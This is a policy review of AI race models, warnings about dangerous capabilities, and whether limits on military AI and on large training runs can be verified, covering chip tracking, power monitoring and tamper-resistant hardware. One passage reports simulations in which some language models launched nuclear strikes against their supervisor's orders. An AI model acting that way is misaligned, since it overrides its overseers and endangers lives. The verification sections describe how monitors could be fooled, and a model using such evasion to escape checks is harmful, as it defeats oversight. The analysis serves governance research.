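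When warnings are voluntary, advanced laboratories stay silent more often than others because they have a valuable lead to lose. If reporting is worth 4 to a laboratory, 18 percent of advanced laboratories with evidence publish it, compared with 28 percent of other laboratories with evidence. The chance that a warning comes from an advanced laboratory falls to exactly 60 percent, and the rival speeds up after 61 percent of warnings.

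A government might pay laboratories to report when they would otherwise stay silent. Raising the value of reporting from 4 to 7 increases the shares that publish to 33 and 50 percent, but the rival then speeds up after every warning. As a result, warnings go from reducing the overall chance of an accident by about 0.02 percentage points to increasing it by about 0.08 points.

A confidential channel to defenders works better in the example, even though it reaches fewer of them. When laboratories can use it alongside public warnings, the rival speeds up after only 8 percent of public warnings. More laboratories report their findings, and the chance of an accident falls by 0.16 points.

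Ding also finds that if a laboratory's only reward for warning is a lower risk of a shared accident, voluntary warnings always reduce that risk on balance. The laboratory bears the burden of both the warning and the added competition, so it will warn only when the protection is worth more. This argument fails if the laboratory also gains publicity, or if the added competition endangers people whose losses the laboratory ignores.

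### From companies to states

Emery-Xu and colleagues write about states, and the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* could be companies or countries. The other three main models are about companies, though Fudenberg and Koh suggest in both of their papers that their results may apply to competition between the United States and China.

The effect of hidden progress carries over most easily from companies to states, because a state will also be tempted to break an agreement if it can gain a lasting lead before its rival notices. Restraint may be easier for a government that cares about its citizens' lives, since the companies in these models lose only their profits in a disaster. But a government may also value military dominance far more than a company values market share, which would make restraint harder.

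The remedies are harder to apply between governments. A government can require companies at home to admit evaluators, but it can't require a rival government to admit them, and the evaluators might see military projects. Ding's confidential channel works because the rival laboratory doesn't see the reports. A state could confidentially warn its own software companies or its allies in the same way. But if it needs the rival government to act on the warning, it has to inform a competitor that might speed up. Incident channels between governments therefore can't fully avoid the problem.

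### What to disclose

| Model | Disclosure it supports |
|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Little about capability, unless enmity is fairly low and cutting corners matters more than skill |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Capability while the outcome is still uncertain, but less when a small lead would decide the race |
| *Racing to Ruin* | Very fast confirmation that a developer has stopped, since a modest improvement can backfire when trust is low |
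| *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* | Internal progress, before companies release their models |
| Ding | Confidential warnings to defenders as well as public ones, with limited rewards for reporting |

Rivals could combine some of this advice by confirming that each project is within an agreed limit without publishing its exact progress. That would expose cheating while revealing less about who is ahead.

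Very little evidence tests any of these models. Emery-Xu and colleagues use historical cases as illustrations, and in most of them the sign of danger is a faster build-up rather than a measured decline in safety. Shortly after Anthropic's warning, OpenAI expanded a programme that gave selected users access to its cybersecurity tools, but the programme had existed since February. Ding concludes that it is impossible to tell from public records whether the warning changed OpenAI's plans. Anthropic had also published test results for its model, so competitors didn't have to infer its progress from the warning alone.

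OpenAI has reported that it started work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. This is better evidence that a laboratory speeds up when it hears of a rival's progress, but the case involved no safety warning.

Experiments have so far used simple games. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), people and language models play companies that choose between safe development and faster, unsafe development. The company in the lead after a hidden number of rounds wins a prize. The language models tend towards extreme strategies, while people vary more. In the game, an unsafe choice endangers only the company that makes it, but the dangers that would justify an agreement between states threaten everyone.

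## Can limits on the military use of AI be checked?

Inspectors can only partly check limits on the military use of AI, and mostly after armed forces have used the weapons. They have almost no way to confirm beforehand that a drone will wait for a human command, because a remotely controlled drone and an autonomous one may differ only in software. This is a major reason Vaynman and Volpe expect attempts to limit military AI to fail. The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann have proposed other things inspectors could examine.

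### The same drone with different software

*Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the UN's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), counts a weapon as autonomous if it can identify, select and engage a target without an operator, even if a person set its target parameters in advance.

Many weapons could come close to full autonomy while remaining under human control. For example, a drone might find, track and rank targets but attack only when its operator gives the signal. Gubrud and Altmann (2013) point out in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* that making such a drone fully autonomous could be as simple as flipping a software switch.

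Inspectors could in principle read the software, but Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, expects armed forces to reject this as far too intrusive. A rival that knew how a drone recognises its targets could learn how to fool it. Even if the inspectors found nothing wrong, the owner could install a different version after they left.

A ban on all uncrewed armed vehicles would be much easier to check, since inspectors can see guns, bomb bays and missile mounts. But about 40 countries had armed drones by 2024, and Altmann doesn't expect them to give these up.

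### What inspectors could check instead

States could exchange data on the number, range and type of their armed drones. European states have long exchanged photographs of their tanks, along with gun calibres and weights, and Altmann suggests that states also report the size of each drone. Such data would reveal a build-up but not whether the drones can attack on their own.

A cap on numbers would still limit what a state could gain by switching to autonomy. Suppose Borland has 5,000 armed drones and 500 operators, each controlling one drone at a time. A software update that let the drones attack without operators could raise the number attacking at once from 500 to 5,000. If a treaty capped the fleet at 1,000, the same update would raise it only from 500 to 1,000. But counting works best for large aircraft and ships, because workshops can make thousands of small drones from civilian parts.

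Tests and exercises are a second source of evidence. Gubrud and Altmann expect that powerful autonomous weapons would need extensive trials under full computer control, which a state would struggle to hide if they were large. Observers at an exercise might notice 200 drones attacking separate targets with only a few operators. They would learn much less from a single drone, which looks the same whether a person or a computer is flying it. A state could also do much of the testing in simulation, or improve its software with footage from remotely controlled attacks in a real war.

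Gubrud and Altmann's main proposal is to check human control after an attack, using sealed records:

1. The operator's console records what the operator saw, a video of their hands on the controls, the commands, and the identities of the operator and the responsible commander. The state keeps this record.
2. A "glass box", a device whose design is public, computes a short code from the record, called a hash. Changing a single bit of the record would change the hash, and nobody can reconstruct the record from it. The box stores the hash with the time of the command.
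3. A second glass box on the weapon records when it fired and receives the code from the console.
4. Inspectors from a treaty organisation regularly collect the codes.
5. Months later, when the record no longer matters to the fighting, the inspectors may ask for it. They compute the hash again and compare it with the one they hold.

The inspectors would discover if someone had edited the record, if a weapon had fired without a matching command, or if it had fired before the command was given. They could check attacks at random or investigate suspicious ones. If 1 percent of the recorded attacks were illegal and the inspectors could recognise them, a random check of 100 records would have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one, and a check of 300 would have a 95 percent chance.

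A state that planned to cheat would therefore try to keep illegal attacks out of the records, for example by using weapons with no glass box. It could also stage the evidence. A matching hash proves that nobody has altered a record since the box sealed it, but the record could have been misleading from the start. An operator might press the button for every target the computer suggests, and the record would still look perfect. To prevent this, Gubrud and Altmann would require commanders to have enough information to judge a target without relying on the machine's assessment. Armed forces that already use software to sort their images would find this requirement hard to accept.

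Drones that destroy themselves when they hit a target pose another difficulty because they also destroy their glass box. Altmann suggests that they send their data to the control station just before the attack, but then both halves of the evidence come from the same place. Anyone who stole the inspectors' database could learn from its time stamps when each attack took place, which an enemy might find useful during a war. Gubrud and Altmann say that a thief would find only gibberish, but that is true only of the hashes.

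Finally, how a weapon behaves in combat can suggest that a machine made the decisions. Altmann's examples are a reaction too fast for a person and a swarm that splits into more groups than any plausible number of operators could direct. Witnesses and online videos may provide evidence of such behaviour. A drone that picks a new target after jamming has cut its radio link is also suspicious, although its operator might be steering it through a fibre-optic cable. Slow attacks by single drones would leave few such signs. Altmann says only that early autonomous weapons "may have been used" in Libya in 2020 and Ukraine in 2023.

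The table applies these checks to three proposed limits.

| | Ban on autonomous weapons that target people | Human control over nuclear launch | Human control over cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Platforms** | Show how many drones a state has, but not what their software can attack | Show how many missiles a state has, but not who or what can order a launch | Nothing useful to count, since ordinary computers will do |
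| **Tests and exercises** | May expose large swarms with few operators | Take place in secret command posts | Take place on private networks |
| **Sealed records** | Could support a claim that a person approved each attack | Would come too late after a real launch | Might reveal how the attacker broke in |
| **Conduct in war** | Speed and numbers may point to a machine | No evidence until a nuclear attack | Victims may see the damage but not who approved it |

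### Weapons that target people

In August 2026, the United Nations and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called for a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects the operator can't predict and those that deliberately target human beings, according to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026).

Of the three limits, a ban on targeting people is the most promising one to check with sealed records. A few secret violations would rarely decide a war, so inspectors could miss some without leaving the other side in danger. Gubrud and Altmann think their scheme would be enough for weapons aimed at people and at minor military targets. They want stronger measures for weapons that could threaten a country's major forces, such as swarms built to attack large weapon systems, because a state would gain more by cheating.

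But the boundary of such a ban would be hard to police. A drone that attacks trucks on its own will kill their drivers, and a software update could enable it to recognise soldiers on foot. Gubrud and Altmann would also exempt some automatic defences against incoming missiles and shells when people can't react in time, provided that a person supervises the defences and they never target humans.

### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

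States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and decides by consensus. In 2019 they agreed on non-binding guidelines. The convention's expert group then spent three years drafting elements of a possible agreement.

The group's December 2025 draft would prohibit the use of autonomous weapons that can't comply with the laws of war, and it calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It would not ban all autonomous weapons that target people, and it does not provide for international inspections. Each state would review its own weapons and investigate its own incidents, and could choose to tell others how it conducts its reviews. Altmann noticed in 2024 that verification played a surprisingly small part in the debate.

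The draft also said that states "shall refrain" from manufacturing, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that can't be used lawfully. The chair removed that paragraph in September 2026. He explained that some delegations objected to "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, and that "should" might weaken existing duties, according to an automatic transcript (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion. Austria called the remaining text a minimum basis for further work, and France pointed out that it was not a treaty.

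The group adopted its report on 4 September, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch judged the report a sufficient foundation for negotiating a treaty, though it did not fully reflect the progress states had made.

The convention's review conference in November did not agree to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law was enough. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one, but the consensus rule let a single state block it.

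The expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an international instrument, and states will decide afterwards whether to make it binding. The conference's Swiss president called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. The new mandate goes beyond listing elements of an instrument, but even a binding version of the existing text would leave each government to check its own compliance.

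### Human control over nuclear launch

In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi endorsed the principle that humans should retain control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither country can check whether the other follows it, because inspectors would have to examine the command posts, communications and procedures that a country must keep secret to be sure it can retaliate after a surprise attack.

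Both governments have a reason to comply anyway, since few leaders want a machine that can start a nuclear war without their approval. A government would be most tempted to automate if it feared that a first strike could kill its leaders before they gave an order.

The principle also leaves open how much AI may influence the person who decides. Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute considers the principle an important point of agreement but sees signs that both the US and China are integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems (AsiaOne, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, 2026). The Pentagon's strategy for connecting its forces, for example, uses AI to analyse incoming information and includes nuclear command and communications (Fujimoto and Benz, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military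 AI Risks*, 2026).

In September 1983, Soviet satellites and computers indicated that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, decided that it was a false alarm, and it later emerged that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for missiles. A rule that a human must decide is worth more if that person has the time, information and authority to distrust the computer, but an outside observer could hardly verify any of these.

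Fujimoto and Benz also describe simulations in which language models played military and political leaders. In one study of 12 models, some launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders. The researchers conclude that nobody could realistically enforce an arms control agreement if states relied on such models for military decisions, because no method can verify how an advanced model will behave in a crisis. The simulations are limited evidence, since they tested models that are now old in invented scenarios. But verification would be a problem even without this evidence, because a government that can't predict how its own system will behave can't convincingly reassure a rival about it.

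### AI in offensive cyber operations

In September 2026, two participants in a long-running dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University proposed limits on AI in cyberattacks. Melanie Sisson of Brookings argued that only humans should be able to initiate AI-enabled attacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed barring AI from autonomously attacking nuclear command systems, and wanted protections for energy, finance and healthcare. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals, according to AsiaOne.

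These limits would be the hardest of the three to check. Even if a victim detects an intrusion into its network, it must still establish which state was responsible and whether a person gave the order. Very high speed might suggest that AI carried out the attack, but a person could still have approved it at the start. If Borland handed over records to prove that an officer gave the order, it might also reveal how it breaks into networks and which ones it can still access.

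Banning all attacks on certain targets would be easier to verify than banning only autonomous ones. If an attack disabled the computers in Arland's hospitals, Arland would have to identify the attacker, but it wouldn't need to know how the attacker made the decision. But states may be less willing to agree to the broader ban, since they might want to attack an enemy's power grid in a war.

Sisson's rule could be useful even without verification. An autonomous system might malfunction or exceed its instructions, and the country under attack might have only minutes to decide whether its rival had ordered the attack. A government that requires human approval lowers its own risk of starting a war by accident, even if its rival doesn't do the same. Jiang's proposed hotline would address the accidents that still happen.

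UN members have a forum where they could discuss such limits. Their talks on state behaviour in cyberspace ended in July 2025 with a consensus report, according to Digital Watch's *UN OEWG concludes, paving way for permanent cybersecurity mechanism*.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

President Trump and President Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026) found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

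Trump himself said only that the two countries needed "joint guardrails", as Catherine Thorbecke (December 2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front*. In China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The American version is a specific commitment about military decisions, while the Chinese version is a principle about AI in general.

The wording also matters, because a person can be "involved" in a decision by pressing a button when a computer prompts them, which may fall well short of "control". Jiang had warned in September that the two countries might use identical language to justify different levels of autonomy, and urged them to agree on a definition of "meaningful human control". After Shenzhen, even their wording differed. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained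 how the arrangement would work.

If the Shenzhen understanding covers all military decisions, it is much broader than the 2024 principle on nuclear weapons. But either government would have to establish what the understanding requires before it could accuse the other of breaking it.

### Can such rules hold without verification?

Altmann considers verification crucial because even states that meant to comply would be tempted to cheat if they feared a rival was secretly keeping autonomous weapons. Fujimoto and Benz say the Biological Weapons Convention lacks inspections partly because private industry is involved and most of the technology has civilian uses. They expect limits on military AI to be even harder to check, since software is intangible and changes quickly.

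However, states regularly respect some rules even though nobody inspects their compliance. Gubrud and Altmann mention the bans on expanding "dumdum" bullets, on weapons whose fragments don't show up on X-rays, and on blinding lasers. Law and stigma can also make violations easier to discover. If national laws required soldiers to refuse illegal orders and report them, as Gubrud and Altmann propose, a programme could stay secret only if everyone who worked on it kept silent. A defector exposed the Soviet germ weapons programme, which had no inspectors monitoring it.

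The record is mixed, however. *AI and Arms Control*, a paper from the Center for a New American Security, finds that the ban on blinding lasers has worked remarkably well so far, but that attempts to limit submarine warfare and the bombing of cities failed to produce lasting restraint. A likely reason is that some limits take away more military advantage than others. An army without blinding lasers has many other ways to disable enemy soldiers, but a submarine that had to get a merchant ship's crew to safety before sinking the ship lost surprise, its main advantage.

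In this respect, autonomous weapons look more like submarines than lasers. Waiting for a human command takes time that a force may not have against an equal opponent, and jamming can block the command. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* points out that these weapons can also make up for shortages of soldiers. Commanders prefer weapons they can predict and stop, so military self-interest may discourage the most erratic autonomous weapons, but it is unlikely to hold back reliable ones that win battles.

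Self-interest is a much better safeguard against automating nuclear launch, because a government that handed the decision to a machine would endanger itself. Stigma may help most with autonomous weapons that target people, which many states already find abhorrent, though it has not persuaded the United States or Russia to accept a treaty. Verification matters most for autonomous weapons that could destroy an opponent's main forces, because one side could gain a great deal by cheating and the other would take a serious risk by trusting it.

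### Who should build the missing tools?

Fujimoto and Benz, who work at a US government laboratory, argue that AI researchers must take a leading role in developing ways to verify limits on military AI. Inspectors under past treaties could measure a missile or its radiation, but there is no comparable test for whether an AI system will behave dangerously. Research on what happens inside AI models has not yet produced evidence that all experts would accept.

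One proposal is for states to agree on which parts of a military system an inspector could examine, such as its code, training data or logs, and for researchers to find ways to do this without exposing secrets. It also includes research on whether limits on computing power could reduce the risks of military AI in particular. Limits that applied only to military AI would avoid burdening civilian developers, but inspectors would first have to know which computers were doing military work.

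Altmann proposes more immediate work for computer scientists, who could build and test glass boxes in simulations, devise rules for weapons that destroy themselves, and look systematically for ways to cheat. He expects the equipment to cost little compared with the weapons, and sees a lack of political will as the main obstacle. The objections that the United States and Russia reportedly raised at the November conference support this view, because they were not about verification.

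Working verification tools might still affect later talks. Altmann notes that governments have sometimes opposed a treaty on the pretext that it couldn't be verified, when they disliked it for other reasons. A US commission on AI judged in 2021 that limits on AI-enabled weapons were "currently technically unverifiable", but recommended looking for ways to verify them. Britain and Norway have practised checking the dismantling of nuclear warheads, though no treaty required it, and Altmann thinks states could test his scheme in a similar way.

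## Can limits on training powerful AI models be checked?

Limits on training powerful AI models should be easier to check than limits on autonomous weapons, because a large training run needs thousands of specialised chips and as much electricity as a small town. Inspectors could start counting chips and visiting data centres now. But they can't yet confirm what the chips are computing without seeing the owner's secrets, and they could miss small, undeclared sites.

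Daley imagines an agreement between the United States and China. Each country would have to declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation, and could carry it out only under monitoring. National laws would require AI companies, cloud providers and operators of large data centres to keep records that nobody could alter unnoticed. A jointly governed technical body would compare the records with inventories of chips and ask for access when the two didn't match.

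Both countries could keep building more powerful models, but each would get some warning of what the other was doing. Daley thinks both might want that warning as long as neither expected a small lead to become a lasting monopoly.

### How large a run must a state declare?

Training thresholds usually count floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs. If the agreement covers runs above 10^25 FLOP, and a fast AI chip such as Nvidia's H100 performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second in practice, a run at the threshold takes about 7 million chip-hours. That is 29 days on 10,000 chips or three days on 100,000.

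The larger data centre leaves so little time to respond that inspectors who need a week to arrange a visit would arrive after the run has finished. Daley points out that detecting a forbidden run only after someone has trained and copied the model is too late to serve as a warning. Monitoring would therefore have to be continuous, with a fast procedure for challenging suspicious activity.

Governments would also have to agree on which computing to count. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes compute thresholds as an initial filter for models that may pose a high risk. It notes a dispute over whether thresholds should include the computing developers use to run a model or to improve it after its main training.

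The strictest thresholds come from a draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt progress towards superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring above 10^22. It would also ban keeping more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

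The ban proposed by Scher and colleagues would have ruled out DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. They chose low limits because nobody knows at what scale models become dangerous. Three other proposals set higher limits, one at 10^25 FLOP and two at 10^27, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026).

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would mean giving up useful AI and the American lead, impose costs on industry and risk leaking sensitive information. They also acknowledge that the political will for it does not yet exist. Because the treaty would leave existing chips in use, a state that abandoned it might be able to resume banned training quickly. If states dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more, but Scher and colleagues wanted to preserve the safe use of existing models.

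### Counting chips from the factory

Chip accounting is practical because few companies can make the most advanced chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Inspectors at chip plants could register each new chip and follow it through packaging and delivery to a declared data centre.

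Inspectors could then visit the data centre, count the chips and install cameras to check that none were removed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a separate MIRI report (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), suggests that such inspections could begin immediately if governments allowed them. They would be intrusive but require no new technology.

Nuclear inspectors also rely on accounting, but their task is easier in one respect because diverted uranium leaves a shortfall in the inventory. A chip used to train a forbidden model stays in its rack, unchanged, so counting chips would not reveal the violation.

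Inspectors would also have to find the chips that companies sold before the agreement. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, mostly without the powers inspectors would have. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. If 1 percent of these missing chips were in one place and as fast as H100s, they could complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP in about a month.

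Knowing who owns a chip is also easier than knowing where it is. Epoch AI has identified the buildings that house only about 15 percent of the chips, although it looked only for large sites.

Chips could help by reporting their own location. Servers in known places would send a chip a message and time its reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply would prove the chip was nearby. The chip would sign its replies with a secret digital key. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location, so the method needs better protection against tampering. The method would spare the owner some inspection visits and might reveal only the chip's general location.

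### Finding data centres that nobody declared

Satellites can find very large data centres by their cooling equipment. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, image-recognition software found every data centre in the sample that used more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but missed all four that used less. Smaller sites look more and more like ordinary commercial buildings, and their electricity use doesn't stand out either.

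There are also many more small data centres than large ones. The world has an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, few enough for intelligence agencies to study individually, but an estimated 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. These estimates leave out factories, cryptocurrency mines and other buildings that also use electricity around the clock.

The draft treaty's limit of 16 chips is more than 600 times smaller than a site that satellites can reliably find. Physical searches can't enforce it, so the treaty depends on tracking chips and on human sources. Another MIRI paper, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), finds that spreading training across many small sites weakens even this limit. It proposes that states register sites by the total memory of their chips as well as by their speed.

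Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that others couldn't be sure of finding a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips if a state tried to hide it. Their estimate of what satellites can see comes from a single public study, and intelligence agencies may do better. They consider hidden sites the weakest point of any agreement on training, because the other checks apply only to chips that inspectors know about. If states tracked chip production, fewer new chips would reach hidden sites, so the problem should be worst when an agreement begins.

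### What did the declared chips compute?

Once inspectors know where a country's chips are, they can ask its data centre operators to account for the chips' time. Suppose Borland has 20,000 H100s in a declared data centre, which gives it 14.4 million chip-hours in 30 days. A training run of 10^25 FLOP would take 48 percent of that time. If Borland can show that it spent 60 percent on permitted work, the remaining 40 percent is too little for a prohibited run that month.

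Lower thresholds require much better accounting of chip use. A run of 10^24 FLOP would use only 5 percent of the chips' time over a month, or 0.4 percent over a year. Under the draft treaty, Borland would therefore have to explain almost everything its chips did.

**Repeating the work.** Borland could log its computations, and inspectors could rerun a random sample to see whether the results matched. To keep Borland's models secret, they would do this in a small data centre that both countries had helped to secure. Scher and Thiergart call such shared infrastructure "a tall order". AI computations don't always give exactly the same result when repeated, so inspectors would also have to decide how large a difference is suspicious.

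**Recording the traffic.** Inspectors need a way to check that Borland's log is genuine. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting devices on every cable that connects a data centre to the outside world. The devices would send Arland only hashes of the traffic, like the codes that Gubrud and Altmann's glass boxes would produce. Borland would keep the data itself and have to produce it for the shared data centre when inspectors asked. If one record in a thousand were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one.

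Cankaya and colleagues have not built the device, but they expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as a few months' work by a small team of engineers. Running the system would cost more, since Borland would have to store all its traffic for as long as the agreement required. The device is meant to stop the results of secret work from leaving through the cables, but it can't directly prevent the work itself. Guards would still have to make sure there were no other connections.

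Inspectors could divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips and allow only a slow connection between the groups. This would hinder training more than ordinary use, because chips that train a model together have to exchange far more data than chips that answer customers' questions. Scher and Thiergart consider this approach especially promising because it needs only small changes to existing equipment and no access to anyone's code. However, the owner could no longer use the whole data centre for permitted training, and better training methods might need less communication, which would weaken the limit.

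Large training runs may be detectable from a data centre's electricity use. During these runs, chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, and their power use rises and falls in step. Running models for customers produces a less regular pattern. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a meter on a data centre's main supply. The simulated meter detected at least 96 percent of training runs that nobody was trying to hide, with false alarms in 1 percent of five-minute observations.

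A false-alarm rate of one percent would mean about three false alarms a day at every data centre. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also tested a full day of readings with a much stricter standard for raising an alarm. The most effective disguise they found escaped detection in 13 percent of runs. In small-scale experiments, training an equally good model with this disguise took two to almost four times as much compute. A meter could therefore deter cheating by increasing the compute it requires. However, the power readings came from a simulation, and other machines with a similar rhythm would also set off the alarm.

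Measurements from real hardware exist only on a much smaller scale. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a test using a sensor clamped to the power cable of a single Nvidia H200 chip. Monitoring software learned the current pattern of permitted work and flagged everything else. It detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

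At that rate, separate monitors on 10,000 chips would raise over 1,100 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to combine their readings. The software also depends on an uncorrupted sample of permitted work. When Kimpson corrupted the sample, the monitor could miss hidden training without any sign of a problem. Inspectors could guard against some of these failures by regularly running known training work to check that the monitor detects it, but this test doesn't expose every corrupted sample.

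### Chips that report on themselves

A chip could also keep a signed record of what it has done, which engineers call attestation. In a more ambitious design, each AI chip would sit in a tamper-resistant case with a second, simpler processor. This processor could confirm that the chip had followed the rules, or stop it from breaking them, for example by preventing it from connecting to too many other chips. Researchers call this design a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG.

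Chips already on sale have some related security features, mainly to protect customers' data from hackers, but a government with physical possession of the chips and years to study them is a much stronger opponent than a hacker. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version of the FlexHEG in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

Building a device that both governments trust may take longer. Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe three ways to do it in *Part III* of a series on FlexHEGs. Experts from both sides could examine an existing design, or they could develop a new one together and justify every choice. If the two sides couldn't cooperate that closely, each could supply its own processor, and the device would lock whenever the processors gave different results. The extra processor would add to the cost, but Aarne and Petrie think an increase from,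 say, 5 to 10 percent of the chip's price would be tolerable.

Inspectors would also have to watch the factories and test samples. If they took apart one device in every thousand, they would have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one compromised device if there were 1,000 of them, and a chance of over 99 percent if there were 5,000. Random checks are therefore fairly good at preventing a large forbidden training run, which would need many compromised devices. They are much worse at preventing theft, because a spy might need only one compromised device to copy a model.

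Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey that found no single method could assure both sides that a chip was free of hidden flaws if a highly capable state wanted to plant one. Their own design avoids the problem by letting each country watch the signals passing through the other's equipment.

Hardware that can restrict a chip also gives power to whoever controls the restriction. If chips needed regular permission to keep working, one country might use a hidden flaw to switch off another's data centres in a crisis. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that several parties should have to approve any such action. A device that only reports violations would be less dangerous, but governments would have to respond to the violations themselves.

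### Asking the people who work there

A secret training project needs engineers, and some of them might report it. An agreement could guarantee whistleblowers rewards and asylum, and let inspectors interview staff in private. Neither step requires new technology. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists whistleblower protections as a verification mechanism and warns that self-reporting by developers doesn't replace outside checks.

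The chance of a leak depends on how many people know. If each person had an independent 1 percent chance of reporting a violation, a project with 200 people would have an 87 percent chance of a leak, and one with 20 people would have an 18 percent chance. But a government would choose loyal staff and threaten them, so the real chances could be far lower. The full scale of the Soviet germ weapons programme stayed hidden for years despite its huge staff.

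The draft treaty would also restrict research that could lead to superintelligence. It relies heavily on insiders because sensors cannot detect ideas. Scher and colleagues think policing this research is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Even so, monitoring them would seriously intrude on their freedom, and AI systems that can do research themselves would make the number of skilled people a less useful guide to feasibility.

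### How soon could such a system work?

Three long reports try to answer this question. One is by Scher and Thiergart, and another is by Baker and colleagues, most of them from RAND. The third, *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), is by Harack, Trager and colleagues, mainly from the University of Oxford.

| | Baker and colleagues | Harack and colleagues | Scher and Thiergart |
|---|---|---|---|
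| **What they want to check** | Work that uses thousands of chips for several months | Work in large and small data centres, even if it is secret | Location of chips, large training runs and tests of finished models |
| **Main approach** | Six largely independent layers: chip security, network taps, power and other sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Special devices in data centres and a separate data centre that both sides have verified | Physical inspections first, with less intrusive technology later |
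| **When it could work** | People-based layers soon; technical layers only after significant research, with no date | Not today, but within five years of serious effort | Inspections at once; most other methods after years of research |

The reports agree that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale training, but that much of the equipment needed doesn't exist yet. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the reports share authors. Miles Brundage worked on both the Baker and Harack reports, and Scher also co-wrote the Harack report.

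The studies differ more in their assumptions than in their conclusions. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume the worst case, in which developers can spread training across many sites with little loss, better algorithms quickly make each chip more useful, and armed forces use AI for secret work that a treaty must still cover. Baker and colleagues consider only large-scale computing, which makes verification easier but would leave smaller projects unchecked. Both groups hope to keep most secrets from inspectors. Scher and Thiergart are more willing to make up for missing technology by giving inspectors greater access, which governments may refuse to grant.

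The three reports also place different weight on sensors. Baker and colleagues think power meters and similar devices could form a separate layer of verification, combined with checks on declared work. Scher and Thiergart think it would probably be difficult to recognise forbidden work from measurements such as power if a determined state tried to hide it. Kimpson's experiments support the more optimistic view, but a test on one chip doesn't show what would happen in a data centre with 100,000.

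The five-year estimate is plausible for building the equipment, but Harack and colleagues don't promise that governments will trust it by then. Their plan needs a data centre that both countries accept as secure, and each would have a strong incentive to plant a flaw in it. In the same report, they expect detailed rules for AI-enabled weapons to remain very hard to verify even after five years, because armed forces would have to expose mobile equipment that they use in secret.

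### Does better monitoring make agreement harder?

Daley doubts that better equipment will be enough. He worries about a version of the transparency-security trade-off in which records of chip use reveal other secrets, so one state shares less and the other asks for more. Domestic politics keeps this cycle going because opponents of an agreement can point to any remaining uncertainty and demand stricter checks, which renew the fear of revealing secrets.

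His remedy is "filterability", which means that each monitoring channel should separate the proof of compliance from everything else in a way the inspected country can check. Experts would test in advance how much a rival could learn by asking many questions or combining the answers with other data.

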